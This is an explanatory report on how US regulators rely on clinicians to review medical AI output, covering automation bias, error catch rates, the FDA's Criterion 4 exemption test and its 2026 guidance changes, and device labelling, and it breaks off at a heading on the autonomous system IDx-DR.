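# Clinician oversight of medical AI: what regulators require and whether clinicians catch AI errors

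## What does it mean to keep a clinician in the loop?

Medical AI is software that draws inferences from patient data, such as scans, blood results, clinical notes or a conversation, and produces a result a person can act on. Much of it is used alongside a clinician, meaning a doctor, nurse or other licensed health professional. The clinician is "in the loop" when they review the output before it affects a patient's care. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom rely on this arrangement. All diagnostic software makes mistakes, and a common argument for accepting it anyway is that a clinician will notice them before they do harm. Researchers have measured how often clinicians do so in radiology, dermatology, sepsis care and work with language models.

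### Kinds of medical AI

A **risk score** is a number that estimates how likely an event is. A hospital might score every patient at discharge on the chance of readmission and send a nurse to visit those with the highest scores. An **alert** interrupts the clinician, for instance when a doctor prescribes a drug that interacts with one the patient already takes. Many alerts fire when a risk score crosses a threshold.

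An **image reader** analyses a scan or photograph. Some hospitals use one to flag CT scans with suspected brain haemorrhages so that a radiologist can look at them first. The newest kind is the **language model that drafts text**. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a system, g-AMIE, that interviews the patient and prepares the case. A primary care physician then edits the case in a review screen and authorises the final recommendation before the patient receives any diagnosis or plan.

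These outputs differ in how hard they are to check. A radiologist can look at the spot that an image-reading tool has marked, but a drafted note may contain thirty statements, any of which could be wrong, and may also omit something important.

### Degrees of involvement

In January 2022, the American Medical Association added a taxonomy of AI to the codes that US insurers use to track and pay for medical services. Frank, Jarrin and colleagues (2022) explain its three categories in *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines*. Assistive software, such as detection aids for mammograms, detects something relevant and leaves all the analysis to the physician. Augmentative software also analyses or quantifies data, for example by estimating blood flow in the coronary arteries from a CT scan, but the physician still interprets the result and writes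 the report. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a clinical conclusion with no clinician involved at the time.

The autonomous category has three levels, which can be told apart by what happens if the clinician does nothing. At level I, the software offers a diagnosis or a treatment option, and the process stops unless a clinician acts to carry it out. At level II, the software starts the process and gives the clinician an opportunity to override it, so the process can continue if the clinician does nothing. At level III, the software acts, and a clinician who disagrees must take the initiative to intervene. The Association's level I is not autonomous if the word means that an output takes effect without a clinician's review.

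Diabetic eye screening is an example of AI used without a clinician in the loop. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects physicians' diagnostic performance, describes the pivotal trial of an autonomous system that examines retinal images. The trial included 900 people with diabetes, and no specialist reread the images at the point of care. The safety case depends on the software's accuracy because no clinician checks its results.

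A middle option between approving every output and having no involvement is to supervise the system as a whole, which many writers call "human on the loop". *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) argues for this model based on 350,000 conversations that patients had with an AI coach between therapy sessions. The paper warns that clinicians who have to read hundreds of conversations may miss serious failures, so they should look at flagged cases and overall quality measures instead. The argument is reasonable, but it comes from people who deploy such a tool, and under this model no human sees a dangerous conversation that the filter fails to flag. Some chatbots combine both approaches. According to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), staff monitor every response from the mental health chatbot Therabot and contact the patient when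 one is inappropriate, though by then the patient has already read it.

### What the clinician is there to do

Law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that policymakers who require a human in the loop rarely say what they want that person to do. The professors list nine possible roles, some of which have little to do with accuracy, such as preserving jobs or slowing a process down. Three of the purposes they discuss matter most in medicine.

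The most obvious reason to keep a clinician in the loop is to catch errors. For example, a radiologist may see that the "haemorrhage" an AI flagged on a scan is an artefact and dismiss it. But human review can miss many errors, as Crootof and her co-authors show with a case from outside medicine. Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system to accuse people of fraud, and a later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong. Where a human had reviewed the accusation, 44% were still wrong.

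A clinician also fits advice to the patient. Software that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that blood transfusions are available, which is reasonable for most people but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. The estimate is correct for the population the software was trained on, but the physician knows about the refusal, which the software does not take into account.

Finally, the clinician bears responsibility, so that there is a person to answer to the patient, the employer and the courts. Crootof and colleagues consider this fair if the clinician has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. They warn that a person without these becomes what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang named a "liability sponge", someone who is blamed for a failure they could not have prevented.

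Regulators treat the first job, and to some extent the second, as a safety measure. The clearest statement is in US law, which exempts some clinical decision support (software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations) from regulation as a medical device. According to *A new era for clinical decision support software*, a summary by the law firm Haynes Boone, one condition of the exemption, known as Criterion 4, is that the maker must intend the software to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on it. A clinician who can see the basis can spot a wrong input or notice that nobody entered the patient's refusal of blood. However, the condition concerns the maker's intent and sets no minimum share of errors that clinicians must catch.

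Making a doctor liable does not by itself stop the software from producing wrong outputs, and a rule that only determines who pays after an injury is a compensation rule. Liability may still make the doctor more careful, and some evidence suggests that stressing accountability reduces over-reliance on software.

### Automation bias and its two errors

The main reason to doubt the clinician's check is **automation bias**, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), the standard general review in health care, covers 74 papers selected from 13,821, some from outside medicine. Most of these papers found that decision support improved performance overall, but they often overlooked the new errors it introduced. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Heavy workload, complex tasks, time pressure and the user's trust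 in the system all influenced the bias. The remedies the review identifies include training users, emphasizing their accountability, displaying advice less prominently, and providing information instead of a recommendation.

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. An **error of commission** is following wrong automated advice. Software that reads electrocardiograms sometimes reports atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in patients who do not have it. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted that wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. An **error of omission** is failing to act because the system did not prompt it. A doctor who expects the computer to warn of dangerous prescriptions may assume a prescription is safe when no warning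 appears.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) reports an experiment in which 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree prescribed for nine scenarios on a simulated system, with correct alerts, incorrect alerts or none. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect alerts raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to warn of a problem, the students missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than they did with no software at all, and most of the errors they missed were serious. Because the participants were students using a simulator, the size of these effects may not carry over to experienced doctors.

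Clinicians also sometimes reject sound AI advice. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, which draws on Singapore's experience, describes professionals who do so out of fear or distrust. An **override**, a decision to depart from the AI's output, therefore can't be judged good or bad until someone checks whether the clinician or the AI was right.

### Measuring the software and measuring the check

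The **sensitivity** of a test or AI system is the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its **specificity** is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. The retinal system that Sánchez describes had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged patients who really have the condition, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is. If 100 of 1,000 people had the disease, a test with those two figures would correctly flag about 87 people and wrongly flag about 84, so roughly half the flags would be right. If only 10 of the 1,000 had the disease, there would be about 9 correct flags and 92 false ones, a positive predictive value of about 9%. A clinician who overrode nearly every flag in the second group would usually be right, but would risk dismissing the nine flagged patients who had the disease.

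None of these figures measures the clinician's performance. Sánchez notes that a model's accuracy does not establish that doctors reason more accurately when they use it. The **catch rate**, the share of wrong AI outputs that the clinician rejects or corrects, measures how well the clinician works as a safeguard. It can move in the opposite direction from average accuracy, as a hypothetical example shows.

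Suppose clinicians judge 1,000 cases twice, first unaided and then with advice from an AI that is right in 900 cases and wrong in 100.

| | Right when the AI is right (900 cases) | Right when the AI is wrong (100 cases) | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician unaided | 720 | 70 | 790 (79%) |
| Clinician with AI advice | 810 | 30 | 840 (84%) |
| AI alone | 900 | 0 | 900 (90%) |

Accuracy rises from 79% to 84% with the AI's advice, so a trial that reported only accuracy would make the software look successful. But the clinicians catch only 30 of the AI's 100 errors. Compared with working without help, they gave 90 more correct answers where the AI was right and 40 fewer where it was wrong. The change in accuracy reflects only the net gain of 50.

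Average accuracy hides the loss because AI errors are rare. Overall accuracy with advice is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.84, which gives the catch rate a weight of only 0.1. If clinicians caught no AI errors, accuracy would still be 81%, two points above the unaided figure, so average accuracy can improve even when the safeguard fails completely.

The bottom row of the table raises another problem for the safeguard, because the AI alone would have scored higher than the clinicians who reviewed its output. If each case has only two possible answers, the clinicians departed from the AI's output 120 times, correcting 30 errors and introducing 90 new ones. This does not settle whether to remove the clinicians, because the table counts a missed haemorrhage the same as an unnecessary second look, and the missed haemorrhage is far worse.

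The AI may also stop being right 90% of the time when a hospital's patients or scanners change. In the example, advice adds 10 correct answers for every 100 cases in which the AI is right and removes 40 for every 100 in which it is wrong, so the gains and losses are equal when the AI is right 80% of the time. Below 80%, clinicians would do better on average without the software, assuming their habits stay the same. A high catch rate protects patients when the software gets worse before anyone notices.

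To measure how often clinicians catch AI errors, researchers need enough errors to study, so many reader studies deliberately include them. A trial of an accurate system in routine care may have too few errors to show how often clinicians catch them.

### What a useful check needs

To catch an error, a clinician needs essentially the same four things that Crootof and her co-authors require before holding a human responsible.

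Time to review AI output is the condition for oversight most easily lost in a busy hospital. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* questions the claim that AI "advises" and the professional then decides, with the example of a junior doctor in a crowded emergency department who follows the department's guideline and consults its new chest pain software. The paper on Singapore notes that requiring professionals to review every AI recommendation could cancel the efficiency gain that was the reason for buying the software. The French company Alan requires a physician to rate each of its chatbot's replies within 15 minutes, which ensures a prompt review but not necessarily a careful one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has warned that automation bias is a particular danger when decisions are urgent, according to JD Supra's *(Don’t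 Fear) the Regulator*.

The clinician also needs information that does not come from the AI. A radiologist with the original scan can form a separate opinion, but a doctor who sees only a score of 0.82 has nothing to check it against. The difficulty of checking also matters. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 more recent studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) report the earlier finding that people are more likely to trust an automated output too much when it is harder to verify. They add that people trust a more accurate system more and so may check it less.

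Experience may reduce over-reliance on AI, though experienced users still show it. Clinicians' skills can also fade if the software does the work every day. In one before-and-after study of colonoscopy, doctors found fewer precancerous growths unaided once they had become used to AI assistance. The study was not randomised, so something else that changed in the same period may explain the drop, but possible skill loss matters for any system that relies on clinicians to notice when the AI fails.

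Clinicians' authority to disagree with an AI tool has to exist in practice as well as in the job description. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives a radiology example in which the necessary powers are spread across a hospital. The radiologist can override an output or change the report the tool has written, a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it. A radiologist who sees the same false finding every morning can correct it each time, but needs a working way to reach the committee or the clinical lead to get the tool restricted or suspended.

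## When does a clinician's ability to review exempt software from FDA regulation?

In the United States, a company that makes medical software must first determine whether the software is a device, meaning a product whose medical purpose brings it under medical device regulation. Congress narrowed this broad legal definition in the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016 and added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section excludes five kinds of software. Four are administrative programs, wellness apps, electronic patient records, and tools that store or display data. The fifth, in section 520(o)(1)(E), is clinical decision support that lets a clinician review the basis for its recommendations.

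Software that qualifies for the exemption needs no FDA review before hospitals use it, and the company first decides whether its software qualifies. The company can ask the FDA for a view, but if it goes ahead without asking, the agency may later disagree. According to Mondaq's *Drawing The Device Line* (2026), companies with nearly identical products can reach opposite conclusions.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on how the agency interprets the section. It does not bind the FDA or the public, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the statute. The statute also lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services end a software function's exemption and treat it as a device, after notice and a comment period, if the Secretary finds that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

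### What the software may take in and give out

To be exempt, software must meet all four of the section's criteria. The first two concern the data it takes in, the third its output and who receives it, and the fourth the clinician's review.

Under Criterion 1, software is not exempt if its maker intends it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (one that tests blood or another sample), or a pattern or signal from a system such as the sensors of an electrocardiogram (ECG). AI that reads scans therefore cannot be exempt, whatever the maker discloses under Criterion 4. Software that marks a suspected nodule on a CT scan is a device even if a radiologist examines the same scan, checks every mark and writes the whole report.

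The result is a little odd, because a radiologist can look at the scan and so check the software more directly than most users of decision support can. The FDA explains that it has regulated such products as devices for many years and that the statute does not change that. In the transcript of the FDA's webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), an official added that a smartphone photograph also counts as a medical image if software analyses it to decide whether a mole is malignant.

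Software can analyse a report of what an image shows without failing Criterion 1. For example, a radiologist's report that a breast lesion falls in category 4 of the standard reporting scale is medical information. So is a summary of what a legally marketed detection program found, such as the number of marks it placed. Exempt software can therefore use the output of regulated AI, so two programs may stand between its user and the scan.

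Repeated measurements are harder to classify. A single laboratory glucose result is medical information, while readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern. The 2026 guidance adds that vital signs taken at separate clinical encounters generally do not form a pattern. Hourly readings of oxygen level and heart rate do form a pattern, as do five successive intervals between heartbeats.

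Criterion 2 requires the software to display, analyse or print medical information, either about the patient or general, such as clinical studies and practice guidelines. In 2022 the FDA's rule of thumb was that medical information is what clinicians might exchange in a hallway conversation. A doctor might tell a colleague that a patient's blood pressure is rising, but would not list hundreds of readings. Under the 2026 text, information that clinicians do not commonly discuss can also qualify if well-understood and accepted sources support its relevance to care. Genetic data with no established relevance to the recommendation still do not qualify.

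Criterion 3 requires the software to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. The professional can be a nurse, pharmacist or therapist as well as a doctor, but software that advises patients or their carers remains a device. The FDA also reads the criterion as excluding a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". Lists of treatments, ranked or not, meet the criterion, as do drug interaction warnings, preventive care reminders and standard order sets. A single answer does not, although the agency has tolerated some since January 2026.

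### What Criterion 4 asks the maker to disclose

For the independent review that Criterion 4 calls for, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- the intended use, meaning the purpose of the software, the clinicians who are to use it and the patients it is for;
- the medical information the software needs as input, with plain-language instructions on how to obtain it, why it is relevant and what quality it must have;
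- a plain-language account of how the developers built the algorithm, covering the general method (an expert panel, say, or machine learning) and the data behind it, so that clinicians can judge whether those data represent their own patients;
- the results of the clinical studies that validated the algorithm, so that clinicians can spot groups in which nobody has tested it or in which its performance varies widely;
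- alongside each recommendation, relevant information about the individual patient and anything unknown, such as a missing or corrupted input value.

A maker cannot avoid this requirement by citing software complexity or trade secrets. In the 2026 text, the FDA adds a warning against information overload and advises makers to put the information that matters most to the decision first. It also says developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether a design meets the criterion.

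Most of the list concerns documentation that a maker can write for any kind of algorithm, which is why the FDA can say that complex AI may qualify. At the 2022 webinar, an official said that even deep neural networks could meet the criteria. At a town hall on 11 March 2026, officials said that a language model may meet Criterion 4 if it sufficiently enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations, according to the transcript. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) contains no worked example of a language model that does. The FDA also wants clinicians to understand how the software's logic applied to the individual patient, which will probably be harder for the maker of a language model to achieve.

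The guidance's example of a treatment list for kidney failure shows what a satisfactory answer looks like. The software takes the diagnosis of end-stage renal disease, laboratory results and demographic details from the patient's record and lists treatment options from practice guidelines. It is exempt because the maker does the following:

- It identifies the users and patients, and the use is not urgent.
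- It names the inputs and sets quality requirements for them.
- It describes the algorithm and identifies the guidelines, which themselves describe the studies behind them.
- It shows how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria for each treatment, and reports any expected information that was missing from the record.

A kidney specialist who doubted one of the options could look up the guideline and see which criterion the software had marked the patient as meeting. If the software had used an old laboratory result, the specialist would have a fair chance of noticing.

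The FDA contrasts this with a tool that lists follow-up options after a woman's annual mammogram. The tool uses her medical record, including the findings in the latest mammography report, and was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The labelling states its purpose, users and patients and summarises its performance, and the decision is not urgent. The tool is still a device because it fails Criterion 4 in three ways. The maker does not adequately disclose which information the tool takes from the record or the radiologist's report. Clinicians cannot find out whether the development and validation data were independent of each other, or how the cases were spread across sites, breast densities and ethnic groups. They also cannot see which variables led to the recommendation for a particular woman.

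That decision does not depend on the tool's accuracy. The example assumes that the tool meets the other three criteria, so the same algorithm with fuller documentation could be exempt. Under Criterion 4, the FDA asks the maker to report validation results but sets no minimum score. It relies on the clinician to read the results and decide whether they are good enough.

Two other examples in the guidance differ mainly in what they disclose. One program ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient's cancer by searching a database of clinical studies, and the other ranks approved depression treatments in the same way. The chemotherapy program is exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient and includes the drugs' warnings. The depression program provides none of these, so it is a device. Some companies prefer not to publish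 how their software works, which is often proprietary, and Mondaq notes that this choice can itself make a product a device.

### Why software for urgent decisions cannot qualify

Software meant for time-critical decisions does not qualify for the exemption, however much information it provides about its recommendations. The FDA reasons that a clinician facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, so the software cannot enable the review that the statute requires.

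The FDA's second reason is automation bias, which it says grows in urgent situations because the user has too little time to consider other information. The only source the guidance cites for this is a 2004 conference paper on time-critical decision support, published by an aerospace institute. This is thin support for a rule about hospitals. The claim is still plausible, since the review by Goddard and colleagues found that time pressure influences automation bias.

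The guidance applies the rule to software that analyses information from a patient's record, detects signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts a clinician. The software passes Criteria 1 and 2 because it uses medical information and no raw signals. It fails Criterion 3 because it produces a specific diagnostic output, and Criterion 4 because the alarm supports a time-critical decision. It is therefore a device, regardless of what the maker explains about it.

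Software that warns a doctor of an interaction between two drugs can be exempt, and the FDA said at the town hall that other alerts may be too, if the clinician has time to consider the basis for them. For example, software can be exempt if it flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug with a narrow safe range. But software that estimates the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and indicates an antidote for high-risk patients is a device, because the doctor would have to act at once.

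When asked about risk scores for patients in intensive care, officials said that what matters is how quickly the clinician has to make the particular decision, and that neither the acute setting nor the type of patient is decisive alone.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA published draft guidance in 2017 and 2019 and its first final version in September 2022. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, explained in *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) that the agency then considered both urgency and automation bias under Criterion 3. Software failed that criterion if it supported time-critical decisions or gave a specific output. In a webinar, the FDA said specific outputs were a problem because a clinician who sees one answer is more likely to accept it as correct, without weighing other information, than a clinician who sees a list.

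On 6 January 2026 the agency replaced that text. It removed urgency from Criterion 3 and put the discussion of automation bias under Criterion 4, where it now considers both the level of automation and the urgency of the decision. An article in the National Law Review pointed out that the new text still listed urgency under Criterion 3 in at least one place, perhaps by oversight. The FDA deleted the reference in a corrected version on 29 January.

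Urgent software is still a device after the move. It used to fail both Criterion 3 and Criterion 4 because of its urgency and now fails only Criterion 4, but failing one criterion is enough. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes urgency as an addition to Criterion 4, but officials had already said at the 2022 webinar that time-critical software could not meet that criterion. The law firm also concludes that the FDA's overall approach to urgent software is the same.

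The new policy on single answers matters more in practice. When only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other criterion, the FDA now exercises **enforcement discretion**, meaning that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements. The software is still legally a device, and the FDA could change this policy because guidance is not binding.

The FDA's enforcement discretion covers software that fails only Criterion 3, so it does not cover software for urgent use, which fails Criterion 4. The guidance pairs each kind of software that the FDA leaves alone with a changed version that it regulates. Faruq and Deoras (2026) marked each changed version with the criterion it fails in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, their slides for the March town hall. Five of the pairs follow.

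| Software the FDA leaves alone | Changed version it regulates | Criterion failed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and one blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours | 4 |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | 1 |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and proposes a diagnosis | Analyses the image itself | 1 |
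| Assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to one care pathway | Recommends a pathway for acute back pain after an injury | 4 |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation | 4 |

The cardiovascular pair is the most instructive because both versions use the same inputs, and a doctor can check the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and blood test result equally well in each. The versions differ in how soon the doctor has to act. A raised long-term risk can wait for the next appointment, while a high risk of a heart attack within a day may call for immediate treatment. At the town hall, the FDA confirmed that the 24-hour score fails Criterion 4 because the clinician lacks time to consider its basis, but added that not every prediction of harm within 24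 hours fails. The forecast window suggests how urgent the decision is but does not determine it.

The FDA's cancer software examples show how far it has moved on programs that give a single answer. In 2022 it gave the example of a program that used a patient's diagnosis and confirmed biopsy results to identify one specific approved chemotherapy drug, and classed it as a device. The 2026 guidance has a new example, a program that uses the same kind of information to tell the doctor that the patient belongs to the group for which a particular chemotherapy drug is approved. This program can be exempt without enforcement discretion. The new wording ties the output to the drug's approved labelling, which a doctor can look up, but both programs give the doctor the name of one drug.

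The change fits poorly with the FDA's earlier reasoning. If clinicians accept a single answer more readily than a list, they will still do so when the maker believes that only one answer is appropriate. As a safeguard, the FDA still requires the software to meet Criterion 4, so that the clinician can see the basis for the answer. The guidance gives examples but no test for deciding when only one option is appropriate, which initially leaves that judgment to the maker.

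### Objections to the test

Criterion 4 depends on the maker's intent, so a company can meet it with a clear account of its data and methods even if no clinician ever opens it. The FDA's position follows from the statute's wording, which exempts software "intended for the purpose of enabling" review and does not require proof that review takes place. In the guidance's kidney failure example, the professional "is expected to have" the time and training to understand the guidelines, but the FDA does not ask the maker to measure whether real users do.

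Usability testing could narrow the gap, and the FDA may ask about such testing when it doubts that software meets the criterion. But when someone asked at the town hall what kind of testing would count, the FDA said it had no specific recommendations. Even a good usability test might show only that clinicians can find and understand the information, not that it helps them catch more wrong recommendations. A later section covers experiments on that question.

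The limit of "time-critical" is also unclear. The National Law Review's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Technology* criticized the 2022 guidance for not defining the term, and Covington made the same complaint in 2026. At the 2022 webinar, Mark Sendak of Duke suggested to the FDA that developers could train an algorithm to predict far enough ahead for a clinician to read the relevant literature, and he asked whether the agency had a cut-off in hours or days. The FDA replied that there was no single cut-off, because urgency depends on the condition, the part of the health system and other factors.

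A fixed number of hours would be a poor rule, since a 12-hour warning leaves plenty of time for some decisions and very little for others. But developers can struggle to predict how the FDA will classify a product. One example in the guidance is software that uses measurements such as daily heart rate and blood pressure to predict that a patient with heart failure will need hospitalization. The FDA treats this decision as time-critical, even though the example states no time horizon.

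Industry lawyers have argued that the FDA reads the exemption more narrowly than Congress wrote it. According to BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*, regulatory attorney Brad Thompson argued that several features of the 2022 guidance, including the time-critical test, had no basis in the statute and constrained both developers and the doctors who use their products. Al-Faruque (2022), in *Legal expert*, reported a similar view two days after the guidance came out. McCarty (2026), in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance*, wrote that the 2022 text had "set a dismal record for pushback".

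The lawyers are right that section 520(o)(1)(E) mentions neither time limits nor the number of options. Their argument was strongest when the FDA considered urgency under Criterion 3, which refers only to supporting or providing recommendations. The FDA has a stronger argument under Criterion 4, because a clinician who has no time to review the basis for a recommendation cannot meaningfully review it. The agency still holds that software giving a single specific output fails Criterion 3, but it has stopped enforcing the requirements in the cases it describes.

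The FDA also issued the 2026 text without a new draft for public comment. The 2022 version had followed two drafts. The second drew 67 sets of comments, some asking the agency to widen its proposed enforcement discretion and others to narrow it. The FDA dropped that proposal from the 2022 text. When it introduced a different form of discretion in 2026, people who favoured a narrower policy had no chance to object first. Commenters might also have caught the leftover wording that the agency corrected three weeks later.

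The FDA defends the update by saying that the statutory criteria have not changed and that much of the update clarifies its existing reading. It issued the January correction under its "Level 2" procedures, which it uses for minor changes and which do not require it to seek comment first. Anyone may comment on the guidance at any time, though the FDA warns that it may not act on comments until it next revises the document. The correction and the small clarifications are minor, but that is harder to say of the policy on single answers, which lifts requirements from a whole class of software.

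### Developments since January 2026

The January guidance is still in place. The FDA listed it as final in early September 2026, and the March town hall explained the text without changing it.

The FDA has, however, begun to ask how exempt software performs in practice. The Cures Act requires the agency to report every two years on the risks and benefits of the software that Congress removed from the device definition. On 14 July 2026 the FDA requested evidence for its 2026 report, with comments due by 13 August. According to Mondaq, the topics included user training, oversight of software recommendations, transparency, alert fatigue and over-reliance. Over-reliance matters most for Criterion 4, because the exemption assumes that clinicians will not rely primarily on a recommendation if they can see the basis for it. The American Hospital Association responded in *AHA Responds to FDA Request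 for Input* (2026). Hall Render's *FDA Requests Input on Non-Device Software Functions and Patient Safety* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance and policy could change if the report finds significant risks.

The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on 18 August on devices that use generative AI and is taking comments until 19 October. The paper concerns regulated devices and does not change Criterion 4, but it is relevant to the idea behind the criterion. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to grade such devices by their autonomy and by the harm a wrong output could do. It also reports that the agency acknowledges some users may be unable to recognise a wrong output and may rely on it to their detriment.

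## How does the FDA rely on clinicians when AI is a regulated device?

Software that does not qualify for the exemption is a device, and companies need the FDA's authorisation to sell most AI devices. According to GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a press release about a study by the company's founder, the FDA's radiology panel had reviewed 1,094 of the 1,430 entries on the agency's public list of AI devices up to December 2025. The clinician the FDA relies on is therefore usually a radiologist looking at a scan that software has also analysed.

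### Routes to market

A device's route to market depends on its risk and on whether a similar device is already on sale (DataGuidance, 2024). Most AI devices take the **510(k)** route, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The **De Novo** route is for a new kind of device with low to moderate risk and no predicate. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it sets conditions, called special controls, for later devices of the same kind, and the new device can serve as their predicate. High-risk devices need **premarket approval**, the most demanding route.

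The 510(k) route tends to keep the clinician's role the same from one product to the next, because a device must have the same intended use as its predicate. For example, a company cannot use a predicate that helps radiologists find lung nodules to clear software that reads scans without a radiologist. That is a different intended use, so the company would need another predicate or a De Novo request.

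### What the label leaves to the clinician

The maker sets out in the intended-use statement what the software does, for whom, and what is left to the clinician. FDA regulations describe several roles for image-analysis software.

| Role | What the software does | What remains for the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Detection aid | Marks places on the image that may be abnormal | Read the whole image, including the parts without marks |
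| Diagnosis aid | Characterises a finding, for example by estimating how likely a lesion is to be cancer | Reach a diagnosis from the image and everything else known about the patient |
| Triage aid | Alerts a specialist to a suspect scan or moves it up the queue | Read every scan to the usual standard, whether or not the software flagged it |

In two De Novo decisions from 2018, the FDA relied on clinicians to review the images themselves. Viz.ai's ContaCT analyzes CT scans of the brain's blood vessels and alerts a stroke specialist's phone when it suspects a large blockage. Under its intended-use statement, the phone shows only a compressed preview. The specialist must open the full images on a proper viewer and assess the patient before deciding on care, and must not use the software to make or confirm a diagnosis. Imagen's OsteoDetect highlights possible wrist fractures on X-rays. The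 FDA described it as an adjunct that does not replace the clinician's review of the X-ray or clinical judgment.

This wording limits what the company may claim, but it has much less effect on how hospitals use the software, because the FDA regulates products and generally not medical practice. A radiologist who looks only where the software has placed marks is using it outside its label, and the FDA has no routine way of finding out.

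The rules for triage aids have a stronger safeguard. The software may not remove scans from the reading queue, and radiologists still read every scan by default. If the software misses a haemorrhage, a radiologist will still read the scan, so in principle the patient is no worse off than without the software. But the scan may wait longer while flagged scans go ahead of it, and the radiologist may read it less carefully because the software didn't flag it.

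### The multi-reader study

To support a detection or diagnosis aid, makers often run a **multi-reader study**, in which a group of clinicians reads the same cases with and without the software. Usually, each clinician reads every case twice, in a different order and weeks apart so that they forget the first reading. An expert panel or a definitive test establishes the right answer for each case beforehand. The analysis accounts for variation among both readers and cases, so that one unusually good radiologist or a run of easy scans does not determine the result.

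Researchers often summarise each condition with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

For OsteoDetect, 24 clinicians read 200 wrist cases with and without the software. According to the FDA's decision summary, the software raised their average sensitivity from 74.7% to 80.3% and their specificity from 88.9% to 91.4%. With it, they missed about 20 of every 100 fractures instead of 25. Because both sensitivity and specificity rose, the software did more than make the clinicians call more fractures.

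This is good evidence that clinicians do better on average with the tool, but it doesn't necessarily show their catch rate. In the earlier hypothetical example of 1,000 cases, accuracy rose by 5 points even though the clinicians gave up much of their own judgment and lost 40 points on the cases the software got wrong. Clinicians who kept their own judgment could show the same rise by gaining about 5.6 points where the software was right and losing nothing where it was wrong.

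The company knows what its software showed for each case, so it could report results separately for the cases the software got right and the cases it got wrong. Published summaries usually give the averages. Even separate results would rest on few errors. If software were wrong on a tenth of 200 cases, the study would contain 20 errors, and having 24 readers look at them would not add new kinds of error. Readers in a study also know they are being measured, have no patients waiting, and see far more disease than on a normal day.

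Triage aids often reach the market without a study of this kind. Viz.ai compared ContaCT's algorithm with the readings of two neuroradiologists on 300 scans, and showed that the software could notify a specialist sooner than the usual process. Neither result measures how often specialists dismiss a false alert. The FDA's choice of evidence makes sense because the company's claim is about speed, but under the label, clinicians are still responsible for catching errors.

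### Testing the clinician and the AI together

In October 2021, the FDA and the Canadian and UK regulators published ten guiding principles for good machine learning practice. Under one of them, developers of models with a human in the loop should focus on the performance of the "human-AI team" and not just the model in isolation. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which regulators coordinate their rules, issued its own version in January 2025 that also covers how people and AI work together. Neither set of principles is binding.

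The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, asks makers to explain in their applications who will use the device, where it fits in the clinical workflow and how much of the task it automates. Besides testing the model's accuracy, the guidance says, makers should consider whether the intended users can find, understand and correctly use the information the device gives them.

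Like usability testing under Criterion 4, this may show that clinicians understand an output but not that they reject wrong ones. The draft sets no minimum rate at which clinicians must catch errors, and the FDA had not issued a final version by the end of 2025.

### An autonomous device: IDx-DR

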